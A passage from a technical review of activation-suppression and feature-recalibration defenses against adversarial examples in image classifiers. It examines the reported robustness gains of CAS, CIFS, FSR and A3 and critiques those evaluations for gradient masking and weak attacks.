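All three increase with relevance and never go below zero. The sigmoid acts as a switch, and Yan and colleagues used it to test whether turning off negatively relevant channels helps. The softplus and softmax also distinguish between more and less relevant channels, which they used to test whether activation should follow relevance. With their settings, a layer of only three channels would get these multipliers:

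| Relevance | Sigmoid, $\alpha=10$ | Softplus, $\alpha=5$ | Softmax, $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.186 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.516 | 0.506 |

The main CIFS experiments use the softmax. At these relevances, it has the smallest ratio between the top and bottom channels' multipliers of the three functions, less than 3 compared with almost 150 for the sigmoid. Softmax multipliers must also sum to 1, so across 512 channels they average about 0.002. A network can preserve a strong signal by giving a few channels very large relevance, or it can make up for the lost scale with larger activations and weights. The first possibility fits the plots in which the CIFS networks had come to depend on a few channels.

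The training loss averages the errors of the final prediction and the probes. With $N$ modules and $p^l$ now standing for the prediction of the $l$-th probe,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\text{CE}(p(\hat x),y) + \frac{\beta}{(1+\beta)N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\text{CE}(p^l(\hat x),y).$$

Yan and colleagues put modules in the last two blocks of ResNet-18 and set $\beta = N = 2$, which gives the final prediction and each probe a third of the total weight in training. If $\beta$ is too small, the probes predict badly and the modules select the wrong channels, while too large a value gives the final prediction too little weight.

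### FSR: separating and correcting activations

CAS and CIFS apply one multiplier to a whole channel and treat the channels they shrink as dispensable. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this discards useful information. They cite Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn to classify images from non-robust features, and conclude that the activations responsible for a misclassification may still contain cues to the right answer. They therefore designed a module to correct those activations.

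The finding supports only part of this conclusion, because it concerns the classification of clean images, not activations that an attacker has altered. Correction works only if the altered activations retain some trace of the original image that a small network can find. This is plausible, because a limited perturbation rarely erases everything, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test it.

FSR begins with a Separation Net, a small convolutional network that takes the activations $f$ and gives each one a robustness score $r$, so two positions in the same channel can be treated very differently. In the version of ResNet-18 usually used for CIFAR-10, the last block outputs 512 channels of 4×4 activations, so the net produces 8,192 scores per image, where CAS and CIFS would use 512.

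The scores become a mask through the Gumbel softmax, a method for approximating a random yes-or-no choice with a smooth function. Kim and colleagues write it as a softmax over two options, which simplifies to

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau = 0.1$. The small $\tau$ makes the mask steep, so during training most values land close to 0 or 1, and a given activation lands above one half with probability $\sigma(r)$. At test time Kim and colleagues replace both draws with the same fixed number. The two cancel, leaving $m = \sigma(10r)$, which is exactly the curve of the CIFS sigmoid with $\alpha=10$.

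The mask is smooth because a strict cutoff has no useful gradient and could produce gradient masking. Smoothness only partly removes this concern. The slope of $\sigma(10r)$ is 2.5 at $r=0$ but about 0.0005 at $r=1$, so once the scores are far from zero, the gradient gives an attacker very little guidance on how to change the mask. The gradient with respect to the activations remains, since they also reach the next layer directly.

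The mask splits the activations into a robust part $f^+ = m\otimes f$ and a non-robust part $f^- = (1-m)\otimes f$. To give the scores a meaning, Kim and colleagues feed both parts to an auxiliary classifier $h$, a small multilayer network, and train it with the separation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \text{CE}\big(h(f^+),\,y\big) + \text{CE}\big(h(f^-),\,y'\big).$$

Here $y'$ is the wrong class that the complete network scores highest. The first term encourages the Separation Net to assign high scores to activations that support the true class, and the second encourages it to assign low scores to those that support $y'$.

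In FSR, "non-robust" means something close to "evidence for the runner-up class on attacked training images". If the image shows a cat and the runner-up class is dog, that could include both activations the attack raised and activations for features that cats and dogs share. The training loss does not distinguish the two, because it never compares an attacked image with its clean version. Clean images also have a runner-up class, so the module may label some of their activations "non-robust" too. Kim and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the small drop in clean accuracy they sometimes saw.

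A second small convolutional network, the Recalibration Net $R$, then computes a correction from the non-robust part. The module adds the correction only where the mask marked activations as non-robust:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \text{CE}\big(h(\tilde f^-),\,y\big).$$

The same auxiliary classifier $h$ judges the result. Before the correction it should see the wrong class in these activations, and afterwards the true one. Finally, the module adds the two parts together. Since $f^+$ and $f^-$ sum to the original activations, the output is

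$$\tilde f = f^+ + \tilde f^- = f + (1-m)\otimes R\big((1-m)\otimes f\big).$$

Written this way, FSR passes the original activations through unchanged and adds a learned correction to some of them. It has no built-in shrinking step, so it can remove a suspect activation only if $R$ outputs its negative. The scores determine where the correction applies and what input $R$ receives, but $R$ determines the correction itself, so a network with poor scores and a capable $R$ could still benefit.

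Gonçalves and colleagues similarly object that such recalibration networks differ little from a model's other layers and that their contribution to robustness is hard to interpret. FSR adds 1.26 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, and some of its effect could come from that extra capacity.

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big(\lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\mathcal{L}^{l}_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}^{l}_{\text{rec}}\big),$$

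where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the loss of plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART, and both $\lambda$ weights are 1. Because all parts train together, the Separation Net also learns from the recalibration loss and may come to put an activation in the non-robust part because $R$ can use it there. Kim and colleagues insert one module, after the fourth block of ResNet-18 or VGG16 and after the third of WideResNet-34-10. Their released code draws on that of CAS and CIFS, but at test time FSR has no use for its auxiliary classifier. No predicted class selects the mask, so there is no class decision inside the module for an attacker to flip.

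### A3: an amplified copy as a bad example

A3 returns to multiplying whole channels. Its scoring function has so few parameters that they can hardly explain a gain in robustness. Gonçalves and colleagues took the idea from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognize inputs unlike the training data. Methods in that field multiply all of an image's activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones. This widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and Gonçalves and colleagues treat adversarial examples as one kind of unfamiliar input. They could not adopt the methods directly because picking out the largest activations is not differentiable, which had contributed to gradient masking in the earlier k-winners-take-all defense, and because the usual exponential factor can become very large.

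A3 pools each channel, multiplies the pooled values by a learned square matrix to get one score per channel, and passes the scores through the same Gumbel softmax as FSR. This gives each channel a mask value $m_j$ near 0 or 1. With 512 channels, the matrix has about 262,000 entries, which are nearly all the parameters A3 adds to ResNet-18. Each score can depend on all the channels, so inputs that share a class or pair of classes can get different masks.

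The module then compares two sums. The first, $s_1$, adds up the absolute activations of the whole layer, and $s_2$ weights each channel's contribution by its mask value:

$$s_1 = \sum_j \sum_{h,w} |A_j(h,w)|, \qquad s_2 = \sum_j m_j \sum_{h,w} |A_j(h,w)|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)} .$$

The factor $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is different for every image. From it the module builds a scale for each channel and can then produce two copies of the activations:

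$$\text{Scale}_j = \rho\, m_j + (1-\rho)(1-m_j),$$

$$A_j^{\text{att}} = A_j\,(1-\text{Scale}_j), \qquad A_j^{\text{amp}} = A_j\,(1+\text{Scale}_j).$$

In the attenuated copy, a masked channel ($m_j=1$) keeps the fraction $1-\rho$ of its activation, and an unmasked channel ($m_j=0$) keeps $\rho$. Suppose the activations add up to 1,000 and the masked channels account for 500. Then $\rho$ is 0.90, so masked channels keep a tenth of their activation and the others keep nine tenths. If the masked channels account for only 100, $\rho$ is 0.67 and the gap is much smaller, with masked channels keeping 0.33 and the others 0.67. If they account for only 10, $\rho$ falls below 0.5 and the masked channels keep more than the others.

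The logarithm produces these proportions. With a plain ratio $s_2/s_1$, the roles would reverse as soon as the masked channels fell below half of the total. With the logarithm and a total of 1,000, they reverse only below about 3 percent. A mask value of 1 therefore normally marks a channel as suspect, whereas in FSR it marks an activation as robust. Gonçalves and colleagues instead justify the logarithm by saying that its gradients stay stable when an attack makes some activations very large.

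The amplified copy exists only for training. In the example with $\rho=0.90$, it multiplies the masked channels by 1.9 and the others by 1.1, which tilts the activations toward the suspect channels. Gonçalves and colleagues run the final classifier on both copies and require the attenuated one to do better, using a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(\text{CE}(p_{\text{att}}(\hat x),y) - \text{CE}(p_{\text{amp}}(x),y),\;0\big).$$

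The loss is zero once the attenuated copy of the attacked image has a lower error than the amplified copy of the clean image. This can happen because the attenuated copy becomes more accurate or because the amplified copy becomes less accurate. Gonçalves and colleagues intend both, since if amplifying the channels a mask selects can spoil a prediction, those channels are presumably worth shrinking. But amplifying the wrong channels can spoil a prediction for many reasons besides vulnerability to attack. The amplified copy in the formula also comes from a clean image, so it provides no direct evidence about how its channels behave under attack.

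A second loss works on the vectors of logits. It asks for the attenuated logits of the attacked image, $\ell_{\text{att}}(\hat x)$, to resemble those of the clean image more than they resemble the amplified logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(\ell_{\text{att}}(\hat x),\,\ell_{\text{att}}(x))/\tau_{\text{cl}}}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(\ell_{\text{att}}(\hat x),\,\ell_{\text{att}}(x))/\tau_{\text{cl}}} + e^{\,\text{sim}(\ell_{\text{att}}(\hat x),\,\ell_{\text{amp}}(x))/\tau_{\text{cl}}}} .$$

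The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. With $\tau_{\text{cl}}=10$, this second loss can only vary between about 0.60 and 0.80, so it has a weak effect on training even with the weight of 5 that Gonçalves and colleagues give it. The ranking loss has a weight of 1, and both are added to the usual training loss. Only the clean-versus-attacked comparison in the second loss directly encourages stability under perturbation, and it applies to the network's output, not to individual channels.

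Like FSR, the module follows the fourth block in ResNet-18 and the third in WideResNet-34-10. At test time the network uses only the attenuated copy. It has no auxiliary classifier at any stage.

### Other successors

Two other modules also correct features. Like FSR, FTA2C (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates robust from non-robust features with a Gumbel-softmax mask and recalibrates the non-robust ones. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, it refines FSR by aligning the features of clean and attacked images more closely, which would supply the comparison missing from FSR's separation loss. It is also far larger than FSR, adding 10.71 million parameters to ResNet-18, which nearly doubles the network's size. EMFF, from *Evidence-Based Multi-Feature Fusion for Adversarial Robustness* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses features from several layers at once. It estimates how uncertain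 the features are and refines them accordingly, using evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and computes its uncertainty from the total.

*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also combines an evidence-based mask with recalibration, for data that show an object through several views. When features are too damaged to repair, it falls back on suppression, using an attention step to reduce their influence. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) separates features by frequency instead of by robustness and recalibrates the high-frequency part, on the premise that perturbations are concentrated there. Splitting by frequency doesn't depend on a classifier's prediction, but the premise would fail against an attack that used low frequencies.

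The four main modules differ most in where the score comes from and in what can change the mask at test time:

| Module | Unit scored | Source of the score | Operation | Behavior at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Channel | Auxiliary linear classifier's weight for one class | Multiplies the channel by the weight, which can be negative or above 1 | The auxiliary classifier's predicted class selects the weights |
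| CIFS | Channel | Gradient of the probe's top two logits | Multiplies the channel by a non-negative value | The probe's top two classes determine the scores, with the true class no longer supplied |
| FSR | Single activation | Separation Net, trained through an auxiliary classifier | Adds a learned correction where the score is low | The mask has no random noise, and the auxiliary classifier is idle |
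| A3 | Channel | Learned matrix applied to the pooled channels | Multiplies the channel by a value between 0 and 1 | Only the attenuated copy reaches the final layer |

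## The gains the authors reported and the checks they ran

All three papers compare networks trained with and without the module. The reported changes range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 38, depending on the attack, the baseline and the checkpoint. Some of the largest gains were measured under attacks that missed adversarial examples another attack had found on the same network.

### Reported gains

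Bai and colleagues report their main CAS results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the last checkpoint and with the usual perturbation limit of $8/255$. In the white-box tests, they attacked the CAS networks using the joint training loss, which adds the auxiliary classifier's error to that of the final prediction. The last two rows of the table come from additional tests with margin decomposition and NAttack, a query-based attack. For margin decomposition, the table gives the result of the stronger of the two versions they ran on each CAS network. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

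| Attack | AT | AT+CAS | TRADES | TRADES+CAS | MART | MART+CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.27 | 86.79 | 83.50 | 85.83 | 82.16 | 86.95 |
| FGSM | 60.46 | 61.23 | 63.68 | 65.21 | 63.91 | 63.64 |
| PGD-20 | 46.50 | 48.88 | 52.80 | 55.99 | 52.67 | 54.37 |
| C&W | 48.97 | 53.33 | 50.90 | 67.17 | 49.44 | 63.16 |
| Margin decomposition | 43.35 | 46.27 | 48.47 | 53.51 | 46.99 | 49.89 |
| NAttack | 45.05 | 83.32 | 49.25 | 79.42 | 49.05 | 81.93 |

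Over plain adversarial training, CAS gained 2.4 points under PGD-20 and 4.4 under C&W. With TRADES, the C&W gain grew to 16.3 points. Bai and colleagues repeated the white-box tests at the best checkpoint and concluded that overfitting does not explain the improvement. CAS still came out ahead, but the size of the gain changed a great deal. On SVHN, the PGD-20 gain over plain adversarial training was 9.4 points at the last checkpoint and 1.7 at the best. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.7 points at the last checkpoint to 7.0 at the best.

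The checkpoint matters even more for CIFS. Yan and colleagues let the attacker vary the weight on the probes' loss, which is a stricter test than a fixed joint loss, and reported the lowest accuracy that resulted. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 44.72 to 48.70 percent at the last epoch. At the best epoch, the two networks were almost level, at 49.47 and 49.76 percent. With WideResNet-28-10, the plain network was more accurate at the best epoch, at 54.17 percent compared with 52.03 percent for CIFS.

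Most of the headline CIFS gain therefore seems to come from avoiding robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had already achieved by stopping training early. Yan and colleagues agree that CIFS reduces this overfitting, and suggest that it does so by deactivating redundant channels. They defend last-epoch comparisons and put the best-epoch results in an appendix. The effect of CIFS also depends on the training method it is combined with. Adding it to friendly adversarial training, which uses gradually stronger attacks, raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.2 points, but adding it to TRADES lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, from 48.83 to 43.65 percent.

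Kim and colleagues report that FSR raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.22 percent with plain adversarial training to 52.47 percent, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 85.02 to 81.46 percent. The 8.57-point gain they highlight in their abstract comes from VGG16 trained with TRADES on SVHN, where accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 45.99 to 54.56 percent.

They also calculated a stricter figure called Ensemble accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under each of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W. By this measure, the 8.57-point gain falls to 4.83 points. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Kim, Cho and colleagues report average Ensemble gains for ResNet-18 of 2.08 points on Tiny ImageNet and 0.67 on CIFAR-100.

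A3 shows a similar gap between attacks. Gonçalves and colleagues report a gain of 9.5 points over plain adversarial training under PGD-20, but only 4.1 under C&W and 5.0 on the Ensemble measure. Because the gain roughly halves when the attack's loss function changes, at least part of it is specific to the PGD-20 attack.

### Attacks that missed known adversarial examples

TRADES+CAS had 67.17 percent accuracy under C&W, an iterative attack, and 65.21 percent under one-step FGSM. The two attacks use different losses, so this is not quite the symptom Athalye and colleagues described, in which a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The comparison with PGD-20 is more damaging, because PGD-20 reduced the same network's accuracy to 55.99 percent. Each successful attack produces an adversarial example for that image, so the network's true robust accuracy can't exceed 55.99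 percent, and C&W must have missed adversarial examples for at least 11 percent of the test images.

The gain of 16.3 points thus mostly measures how badly the C&W attack performed. If each network is judged by the lower of its PGD-20 and C&W scores, CAS gains 5.1 points with TRADES and 2.4 with plain adversarial training. At the best checkpoint, as at the last one, accuracy was higher under C&W than under FGSM for both TRADES+CAS (67.77 against 63.94 percent) and MART+CAS (69.91 against 64.23).

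The TRADES baseline could contribute to the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, cites Li and colleagues, who found gradient masking in TRADES under some training settings. But in Bai and colleagues' tests, C&W was stronger than PGD-20 against plain TRADES and became much weaker only after they added CAS.

Bai and colleagues also tried two attacks that had broken earlier activation defenses. One, a 100-step version of PGD that averages gradients to handle a jagged loss, reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defense to 16.72 percent but left AT+CAS at 53.20 percent, well above its 48.88 percent under ordinary PGD-20. The other, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages gradients over a defense's random choices and left AT+CAS at 56.47 percent. They took both results as evidence that CAS does not depend on randomness. That may be true,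 but we can learn little about the network's robustness from a 100-step attack that does worse than a 20-step one.

NAttack produced the largest discrepancy. It learns a distribution of perturbations likely to fool the network, using only the network's outputs. Bai and colleagues allowed it up to 20,000 queries per image on 1,000 test images. Against plain adversarial training it did about as well as PGD-20, leaving 45.05 percent accuracy. Against AT+CAS it left 83.32 percent, close to the clean accuracy of 86.79. Yet PGD-20 had already shown that more than half the test images were vulnerable. CAS had made the network's outputs less useful to an attacker searching for those perturbations.

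A result from Yan and colleagues fits this explanation. When they attacked only the final prediction of their own CAS network, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 88.45 percent, higher than its 86.73 percent on clean images. Following the gradient of the final prediction apparently moved images away from misclassification. NAttack does not use that gradient directly, but it scores perturbations using the same final outputs.

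In Kim and colleagues' comparison of the defenses, the AT+CAS network kept 49.91 percent accuracy under PGD-100, the strongest single attack of the four, but its Ensemble accuracy was 46.46 percent. This gap is a subtler sign of trouble, because it shows that the attacks succeeded on substantially different images and each missed adversarial examples that another found. For plain adversarial training, the gap was only 0.9 points. CAS's advantage over that baseline was 3.5 points under PGD-100 and 1.0 by the Ensemble measure.

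The very large C&W gain also did not reappear in a later test. Gonçalves and colleagues trained TRADES+CAS with the official code and recommended settings, and accuracy under C&W rose from 48.93 to 49.05 percent.

### Larger margins and the distance to the boundary

Bai and colleagues attribute the C&W results to larger margins. They argue that suppressing channels makes each class more compact and separates it further from the others, which hinders attacks that try to close the margin between two classes. They support this with two-dimensional projections of the penultimate layer, in which the classes look better separated with CAS. They explain the NAttack results the same way, since that attack uses a similar margin objective. Kim and colleagues repeat the explanation for both CAS and CIFS.

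But the margin is a difference between logits, while robustness depends on a distance between images. Write the margin as $\mu(x) = z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i$. The decision boundary lies where $\mu(x)=0$. If the margin were linear around a correctly classified image, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary would be

$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{\mu(x)}{\|\nabla_x \mu(x)\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute slopes for all pixel values. With a margin of 2 and total slope of 100, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the boundary is 0.02 away, or about $5/255$. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives a margin of 20 and a slope of 1,000, and leaves the boundary where it was. CAS can rescale activations in much this way, because nothing in its formula limits the multipliers.

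Scaling alone would not stop a C&W attack on the final logits, however, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when the margin grows tenfold. Scaling would weaken a cross-entropy attack more, because its gradient vanishes. The CAS results show the reverse, with PGD-20 on cross-entropy succeeding where C&W fails. If the boundary had moved further away, PGD-20 would have had trouble reaching it too.

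The joint loss may explain both the weak C&W attack and the stronger PGD-20. The gradient of the final logits does not show where the CAS mask switches, so the attack depends on the auxiliary term for that information. With a margin loss, large final logits can dominate the sum, leaving the auxiliary term with little effect. With cross-entropy, the final term shrinks when the network is confident, so the auxiliary term dominates. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

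### What the masking checks can detect

Bai and colleagues knew that larger margins might mislead an attack, and they tested CAS with an attack designed for that problem. In *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), Ma, Huang and colleagues had pointed out that the margin loss has two terms, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, which may be the wrong one. In their one-dimensional example, lowering the true logit pushes the input to +2, where the classification is still correct, while an adversarial example lies at −2.

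Their margin-decomposition attack therefore optimizes only one of the margin's two terms for the first 20 steps, alternating terms across restarts, and then optimizes the whole margin for the remaining 80. It also starts with large steps to escape flat regions. Ma also co-wrote the CAS paper.

Applied to the joint loss of TRADES+CAS, the attack left 55.53 percent accuracy, compared with 67.17 under ordinary C&W. So a margin-based attack could succeed against CAS after all. When Bai and colleagues aimed it at the auxiliary classifier's loss alone, accuracy fell further, to 53.51 percent. The same thing happened with the other two baselines:

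| Network | Joint loss | Auxiliary loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| AT+CAS | 49.56 | 46.27 |
| TRADES+CAS | 55.53 | 53.51 |
| MART+CAS | 55.75 | 49.89 |

They concluded that CAS is robust to margin decomposition, and it does stay 2.9 to 5.0 points ahead of the baselines. But the table shows that the joint loss, which they used for all their headline white-box results, was not the strongest target. They reported no margin-decomposition result for the final loss alone.

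Bai and colleagues also checked the defense by increasing the perturbation limit. Under PGD-20, AT+CAS fell from 79.15 percent accuracy at $2/255$ to 48.88 at $8/255$ and 2.48 at $32/255$. They say this proves that the robustness does not come from obfuscated gradients, the form of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had studied. The drop rules out a complete failure of the attack, since a network with useless gradients might have stayed accurate at $32/255$. But an attack that misses one vulnerable image in five at $8/255$ could produce the same decline, because larger limits make adversarial examples easier to find. Bai and colleagues also ran the check only with PGD-20, not with C&W or NAttack, which had produced the suspicious results.

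Kim and colleagues checked FSR with three tests from Athalye and colleagues: attacks with full access to the model should be stronger than those without it, accuracy should fall as attack iterations increase, and accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit grows, reaching zero when there is no limit. AT+FSR passed all three. Gonçalves and colleagues later applied a similar three-part check to A3.

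A defense can pass the first test because of the problem the test is meant to detect. AT+CAS would pass easily, because NAttack did far worse than PGD-20, but NAttack did badly because the network's outputs were misleading. With FSR, the defended network passed but, oddly, the baseline of plain adversarial training failed. Kim and colleagues gave NAttack up to 40,000 queries on 1,000 images. AT+FSR scored 52.65 percent under NAttack and 49.44 under C&W, while the baseline scored 39.55 under NAttack and 46.37 under PGD-100. Sampling error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, too small to explain the baseline's lower score under NAttack. Either the white-box attacks overestimated the baseline's robustness or the two kinds of attack ran under different conditions. In both cases, FSR's 13-point gain under NAttack is hard to interpret, and it is far larger than the 2.8-point gain in Ensemble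 accuracy.

Ma and colleagues provide direct evidence that a defense can pass such checks even when attacks overestimate its robustness. They applied all five of the original tests to four adversarially trained defenses from other groups, and all four passed. PGD was stronger than FGSM on each defense, and it succeeded on every image when they removed the perturbation limit. Transfer and query-based attacks were weaker than PGD, and 100,000 random samples per image found no adversarial examples for images where PGD had failed. Yet the margin decomposition attack reduced the defenses' accuracy to between 39 and 45 percent, from between 60 and 72 percent under PGD. Running PGD for 400 steps from 100 random starts still left their accuracy at 56 percent or more.

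The checks compare attacks with one another, so they can't expose a weakness that all the attacks share. Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a training method that shifts some of a label's weight from the correct class to the others. Adding it to adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32 to 51.15 percent, but accuracy under the margin decomposition attack fell from 44.70 to 44.54 percent. The PGD gain was larger than those CAS, CIFS and FSR achieved over plain adversarial training in their main ResNet-18 tests with PGD on CIFAR-10.

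## Attacks built to break earlier activation defenses

Two defenses older than CAS, stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all, keep or discard activations according to size. Both lost almost all their robust accuracy to attacks built specifically for them. Two others, feature denoising and adversarial neural pruning, are closer to CAS because they add to adversarial training, but there is less evidence about them.

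### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such games is generally random, so they randomized the network. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes $r$ random draws from the activations $h_j$ of each layer, with replacement. The probability of picking activation $j$ on one draw, and of picking it at least once, are

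$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r .$$

SAP makes $r$ random draws from a layer's activations and zeroes those it never draws. It divides each of the others by $q_j$, the probability of being drawn at least once, which keeps each activation's expected value the same. The recommended $r$ equals the number of activations in the layer. With 1,000 activations, one of average size survives with probability 0.63, and one a tenth as large with probability 0.10. If the small one survives, the division multiplies it by about ten. SAP therefore either zeroes a weak activation or raises it to roughly the layer's average.

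The method can be added to a trained network without further training. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and gained 7.8 points of accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The gain was negligible for small perturbations. The baseline was also weak, since only 20 percent of its training images were adversarial, with changes of at most two levels. Most of the tests used one-step FGSM.

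Pruning hides the gradient because the gradient on each pass comes from a different random subnetwork. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten passes at every step of an iterative attack. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and to 0 percent at $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about $8/255$).

Those figures came from a weakened copy of the defense. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain that SAP is supposed to average its outputs over many passes, and that Carlini's re-implementation had left this out. Without averaging, he had to double the number of draws to keep clean accuracy near 83 percent, so the network pruned less. When they restored the original number of draws and averaged over 100 passes, the old attack no longer worked, pushing fewer than half of the images into a chosen wrong class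 even after more than 10,000 steps.

Dhillon and Carlini found that adversarial examples crafted on the unpruned network succeeded 70 percent of the time against the pruned one, more often than examples made by differentiating through the pruning. They therefore ran the network forward with pruning but computed the gradient as if there were none, which reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent. This is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker replaces a troublesome component with a similar, smoother one for the gradient computation only.

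The substitution works because SAP behaves like the original network on average, which is also how it preserves clean accuracy. Such substitutions don't always help, and Dhillon and Carlini warn that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack worse.

For more than two years, the published break relied on the wrong evidence for a correct conclusion. A successful attack is easy to check, because anyone with the network can run the altered images through it and count the errors, but the count applies only to the network the attacker had. A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, as the 10,000 wasted steps illustrate. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs one method that works while a defender has to show that none can.

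### K-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made the selection deterministic. Their activation function replaces the usual ReLU throughout the network and keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer:

$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

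The defended networks typically kept the largest 10 or 20 percent of each layer's activations and set the rest to zero. Suppose activation $i$ is just above the cutoff and activation $j$ is just below it, both with a value of about $v$. A tiny change to the image can push $j$ above the cutoff and $i$ below it. The input to the next layer then jumps by $v(W_j - W_i)$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the next layer's weights for the two activations. Keeping fewer activations raises the cutoff, which makes $v$ and the jumps larger.

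Xiao and colleagues wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", which amounts to deliberate gradient masking. They proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction almost always changes the set of winners. They argued that training still works because a network has far more weights than inputs and the jumps are sparse in the space of weights. They knew of no smooth approximation that would allow a BPDA attack, and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

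On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that kept 10 percent of its activations had a robust accuracy of 13.1 percent with ordinary training and 50.7 percent with adversarial training, compared with 0 and 43.6 percent for the same network with ReLU. Each figure is the lowest across five attacks. Four of them used the network's gradients, and the fifth used adversarial examples transferred from another network.

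Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a line away from a test image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1 percent. The gradient gives only the slope of the current stretch, so an attack can't use it to predict the next jump.

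Their attack instead used the average slope over a wider area, estimated at each step from 20,000 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation $8/255$. Their printed formula averages the network's gradients at these points, although the text explains the attack in terms of differences in the loss itself, which would also reflect the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0 percent for the ordinary network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one.

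The attack evaluates about two million perturbed copies per image, so k-winners-take-all did increase the computation needed to find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reject that as robustness, because the network is just as vulnerable if a slower attack succeeds.

Tramèr and colleagues also criticized the transfer test, which used adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network. Xiao and colleagues had considered this the strongest attack available without gradients. But two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside, and transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the test weak, because the attacker lacked the full training set and could not query the network. Croce and Hein's results with Square Attack suggest that queries would have helped.

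The adversarially trained network's collapse to 0.16 percent is more surprising, since adversarial training alone would have left it far more robust. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to the attack used in training. If PGD cannot reliably find adversarial examples on a jagged network, the network never learns to resist them. Athalye and colleagues had seen this with thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its claimed accuracy when combined with adversarial training was 80 percent, but their attack reduced this to 30 percent, well below that of adversarial training alone.

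### The re-tests in the CAS paper

Bai and colleagues trained their own versions of both defenses on ResNet-18 and attacked them with methods based on those two attack papers. The table compares their results with the published breaks, in percent, with perturbations limited to about $8/255$. The "standard attack" column gives the originally reported accuracy for the networks that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and accuracy under PGD-20 for the networks that Bai and colleagues trained.

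| Defense | Attacked by | Standard attack | Purpose-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-winners-take-all, ordinary training | Tramèr and colleagues | 13.1 | 0 |
| K-winners-take-all, adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| K-winners-take-all, 20 percent kept | Bai and colleagues | 50.72 | 16.72 |
| SAP, on an undefended network | Dhillon and Carlini | – | 0.1 |
| SAP | Bai and colleagues | 46.35 | 19.98 |

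The remaining 17 and 20 percent in Bai and colleagues' tests are probably not real robustness. Bai and colleagues tested a k-winners-take-all network that kept twice as many activations as the one Tramèr and colleagues broke, and they attacked it with a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Against SAP, they averaged gradients over the randomness, which Dhillon and Carlini had found ineffective against a correct implementation. Both figures are still far below the 46.50 percent that plain adversarial training kept under PGD-20 in Bai and colleagues' paper.

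The same two attacks were not designed for CAS, and both were weaker than PGD-20 against it. CAS makes no random choices, and there is no obvious reason for its loss to have dense jumps. Tramèr and colleagues describe reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one as a common mistake.

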